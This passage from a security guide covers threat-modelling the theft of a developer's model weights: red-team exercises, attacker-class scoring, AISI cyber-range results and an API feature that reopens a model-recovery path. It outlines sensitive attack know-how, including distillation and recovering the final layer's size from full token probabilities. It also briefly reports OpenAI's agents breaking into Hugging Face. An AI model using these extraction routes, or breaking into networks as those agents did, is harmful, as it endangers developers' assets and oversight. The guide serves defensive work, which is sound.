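τ is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. If the groups disagree on five pairs, all among the lower-ranked paths whose order was already uncertain, τ is 18/28, or 0.64. If the second group instead moved C2 (an insider copies the weights) from first place to fifth and changed nothing else, the groups would disagree on only four pairs and τ would rise to 0.71. That disagreement is much more serious because it concerns the developer's first priority, so the engineers look at which pairs differ as well as how many.

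Two groups can agree on a ranking and still have missed the same attack. To estimate how many weaknesses they missed, the engineers ask both groups to list weaknesses specific to the company's own systems. One group finds 12, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. Biologists who count fish by catching them twice would estimate the total as:

N = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The groups found 16 different weaknesses between them, so they probably missed about four. The formula assumes that the groups search independently and that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. Colleagues tend to notice the same obvious weaknesses, which makes the estimate too low.

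The Center for Threat-Informed Defense recommends balancing attacks that a team can imagine with attacks that have already happened. If the example developer kept only attacks that have already happened, it would leave both poisoning paths and the physical attack at the partner cloud out of its analysis. The Center also counts attacks in which the attackers used a company only to reach its partners or customers, as they used LiteLLM to reach Mercor.

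### Attack exercises

In an authorised attack exercise, testers who have the managers' written permission try to break in. Engineers put a dummy checkpoint in the object store. It has the same size and permissions as a real one but contains random numbers instead of weights. The testers have to get a copy of it out of the data centre. Few people know about the exercise in advance, so it also tests the staff who watch the alarms.

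Some testers start from outside, some with a researcher's login session, and some with control of a research job that can already read the dummy file. If they all started outside and failed at the login page, the exercise wouldn't test the later defences. Starting further in also exposes mistakes like the one the engineers made with C1 (a stolen researcher credential), when they estimated the intruder's chance of sending the weights out as if the intruder had no permissions.

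| Result | What it shows | What the engineers do |
|---|---|---|
| Testers succeed by a predicted route | The route works for attackers at least as capable as the testers | Close the route and repeat the test |
| Testers succeed by an unlisted route | The threat model lacks a path | Add the path and find out why they missed it |
| Testers succeed and nobody notices | The attack may be harder to detect than its rating implies | Correct the rating and the alarms |
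| Testers fail | These testers couldn't do it in the time they had | Start the next test beyond the defence that stopped them |

Engineers learn more when the testers succeed than when they fail. RAND defines each class of attacker to include the abilities of all the weaker ones, so a route that works for an OC2 team should also work for OC4. If the testers fail, an OC4 attacker might still succeed, because it has far more labour. Five testers working for three weeks put in 15 person-weeks, while an OC4 operation with 100 people and a year has 5,200, almost 350 times as many. The testers also obey the law, so they won't blackmail a researcher or bribe a technician at the partner cloud.

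Even for the testers themselves, a few failures are weak evidence of a low success rate. After three independent failures, their true success rate could still be as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The developer can't test every path this way. A full test of D1 (poisoned web pages) would mean poisoning a complete pre-training run, and a test of S3 (physical access at the partner cloud) needs the partner's consent.

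### Outside audits

A brief search found no published outside test or audit of how well a frontier developer protects its weights. Hurel and colleagues count 30 models that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed between 2023 and 2025, and name several private evaluators. But these organisations mainly study what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, so their tests provide little evidence about who could copy its weights.

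After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike help establish what the agents had done in both companies' networks (OpenAI, 2026). METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, assessed the agents' behaviour. All three were investigating one incident, which is a different task from finding out whether a thief could take OpenAI's weights.

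Developers may have commissioned audits that they keep private. RAND accepts that a company can't responsibly share everything in its threat model, but it also warns that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond the company. A short public summary would avoid most of the danger of disclosure. It could state the class of attacker the testers imitated, where the testers started, how long the test lasted, whether they got a copy of the weights out and whether they tried again after repairs, without describing the route they took.

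### Changes that reopen the analysis

A finished threat model describes the company as it was on a particular date. The engineers therefore list the changes that would make the model wrong and, for each change, the earliest step they would have to redo.

| Change | Step to reopen | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| New training cluster or partner | Description of the system | Zones and crossings at the new site; whether C4 applies there because it keeps backups on tape |
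| New kind of checkpoint | Inventory of copies | Who can read it; whether its format can run code; whether it is small enough to get out under the daily cap |
| Wider access to weights or the API | Elimination | Whether a condition that was missing now exists |
| New model abilities | Choice of attackers | Whether a state might now give the model top priority; what an AI agent could do with its account |
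| Incident at the company or a supplier | Attack paths | Whether the attacker's route is on the list |
| Better tools for attackers | Choice of attackers | Which class can now carry out each attack; then the sophistication ratings |

When the engineers reopen a step, they redo the later steps only for the affected entries. For example, a new cloud partner changes S3 but not D1.

Some changes are gradual and unannounced, so the analysis also needs a review date. Because of what AI models did in AISI's tests, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). That would include RAND's 2024 scores.

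### AI and the estimates for weaker attackers

AISI measures AI models' attacking skill in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. In one range, The Last Ones, the attacker must complete 32 steps to take over a company network, starting with reconnaissance. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

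In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint of the same model. In December, AISI published tests on a harder range called Zero Energy.

| Month (2026) | Range | Model | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
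| May | Cooling Tower (industrial equipment) | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The rise from three to six is weak evidence by itself. If both checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still come out ahead by at least this much about 18% of the time by chance. But the newer one also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. The example developer had planned to review its attacker estimates whenever a company released a new model. It now also reviews them when testers report better results for a model already in use.

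The Last Ones is easier to attack than a real network in several ways. The model starts with access to the network instead of having to break in. Nobody is defending the network, there are few defensive tools, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

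Zero Energy removes some of these weaknesses. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network with no deliberately planted way in, whose design had been through a security review. The models started without a login and had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. Help Net Security reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra has only 11 runs because an infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

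The test still leaves out much of what protects a real company. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections for stored passwords. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no staff or AI system responding to alarms. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal services they should have had to break into first. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he also said that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

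Irregular, a company that specialises in such tests, reports similar results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of Irregular's exercises on finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In exercises on evading detection, the two models were almost equal, at 52% and 51%. GPT-6 Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. On this evidence, attackers' technical skill has improved faster than their ability to stay hidden, so monitored alarms are still worth paying for.

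These results bear directly on RAND's scores, which assume an average company as the victim. A model could supply the skill that an amateur lacks. At $168 a run, an OC1 attacker with $1,000 could afford five. The engineers ask three questions about each attack vector:

1. Does the attack mainly require technical skill that a model has shown?
2. Can this class of attacker get such a model without its safeguards?
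3. Does the attack also need money, people or physical access that a model can't provide?

If the answers are yes, yes and no, they give OC1 the score that RAND gave OC2, and OC2 the score that RAND gave OC3. This mostly affects the 15 vectors in RAND's four categories of ordinary hacking. Scores for bribery, break-ins and tampered hardware stay the same. The rule is crude, and interviewing RAND's experts again would be better, but it raises estimates only where there is evidence.

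The hardest of the three questions is whether weak attackers can get the model. Haigh expects openly downloadable models to reach Astra's level during 2027, because AISI found that they trail the best models by four to six months in cyber skills. Before the Astra results, however, AISI cautioned that its measurements didn't predict whether open models would match the latest jumps. The engineers therefore prepare the higher scores now and will adopt them when an open model reaches that level, or earlier if attackers find a reliable way around the safeguards of a public model.

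AI can also increase the danger by letting attackers make more attempts, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals. RAND's scores are for one operation, so they don't reflect a rise in the number of attempts. If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, going from ten attempts to a hundred raises the chance of at least one success from 18% to 87%.

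In the threat matrix for OC1 to OC3, the engineers lower the sophistication required for S1 (a flaw in the inference server) from 4 to 3. S1's score rises from 3.8 to 4.2, the same as D1's. S3 stays at 3.3 because a model can't physically enter the partner's building. The matrix for OC4 stays the same because it gives sophistication zero weight.

The attacker estimates need more frequent reviews than the rest of the analysis. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and newer models then beat that trend. AISI says the trend is not a forecast or a law, and it had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. At the estimated rate, task length would grow almost sixfold between yearly reviews but only about 56% between quarterly ones, so the engineers choose quarterly reviews.

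### The return of S4

Six months later, the product team wants the API to show how confident the model is in each word by returning the probabilities of all 200,000 possible tokens. The engineers had ruled out S4, the recovery of part of the model, because outsiders couldn't get these probabilities. The API lead, who owns the S4 entry, sees the plan before release and reopens the entry.

The missing condition would now exist. The model's last layer works with 16,000 internal numbers, so an attacker would need complete sets of probabilities for slightly more than 16,000 questions, which one customer could ask in a day. The engineers rate S4 at 2 for impact, because it exposes only about 0.3% of the weights, 4 for difficulty of detection and 3 for sophistication:

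score of S4 = (3 × 2 + 1 × 4 + 2 × (6 − 3)) / 6 = 16/6 ≈ 2.7

S4 comes last of the nine paths and also has the lowest score in the OC4 matrix, 2.5. If the engineers had reopened only this entry, they might have approved the feature.

But the same probabilities make S2, distillation through the API, more effective. The engineers therefore raise the impact of S2 from 3 to 4, which raises its score from 3.7 to 4.2 for OC1 to OC3 and from 3.0 to 3.8 for OC4. The feature's main risk is therefore that an attacker can distil a better copy of the model, and S4 adds little to it.

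The engineers suggest returning only the five most likely tokens. An attacker would need at least 40,000 requests per question to collect a complete set five at a time, or 640 million for 16,000 questions. The attacker would also need a way to push chosen tokens into the top five, which the API doesn't offer. The engineers raise S4's sophistication rating to 4, and its score falls to 2.3. They keep S4 on the list because nobody has ruled out a cleverer method. S2 keeps its higher score because the top five tokens usually account for most of the probability.

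The managers approve the smaller feature, with a lower limit on the number of answers for accounts that use it. Before the release, testers with an ordinary paid account try to work out how many internal numbers the last layer has. The developer knows there are 16,000, so it can tell at once whether they have succeeded.
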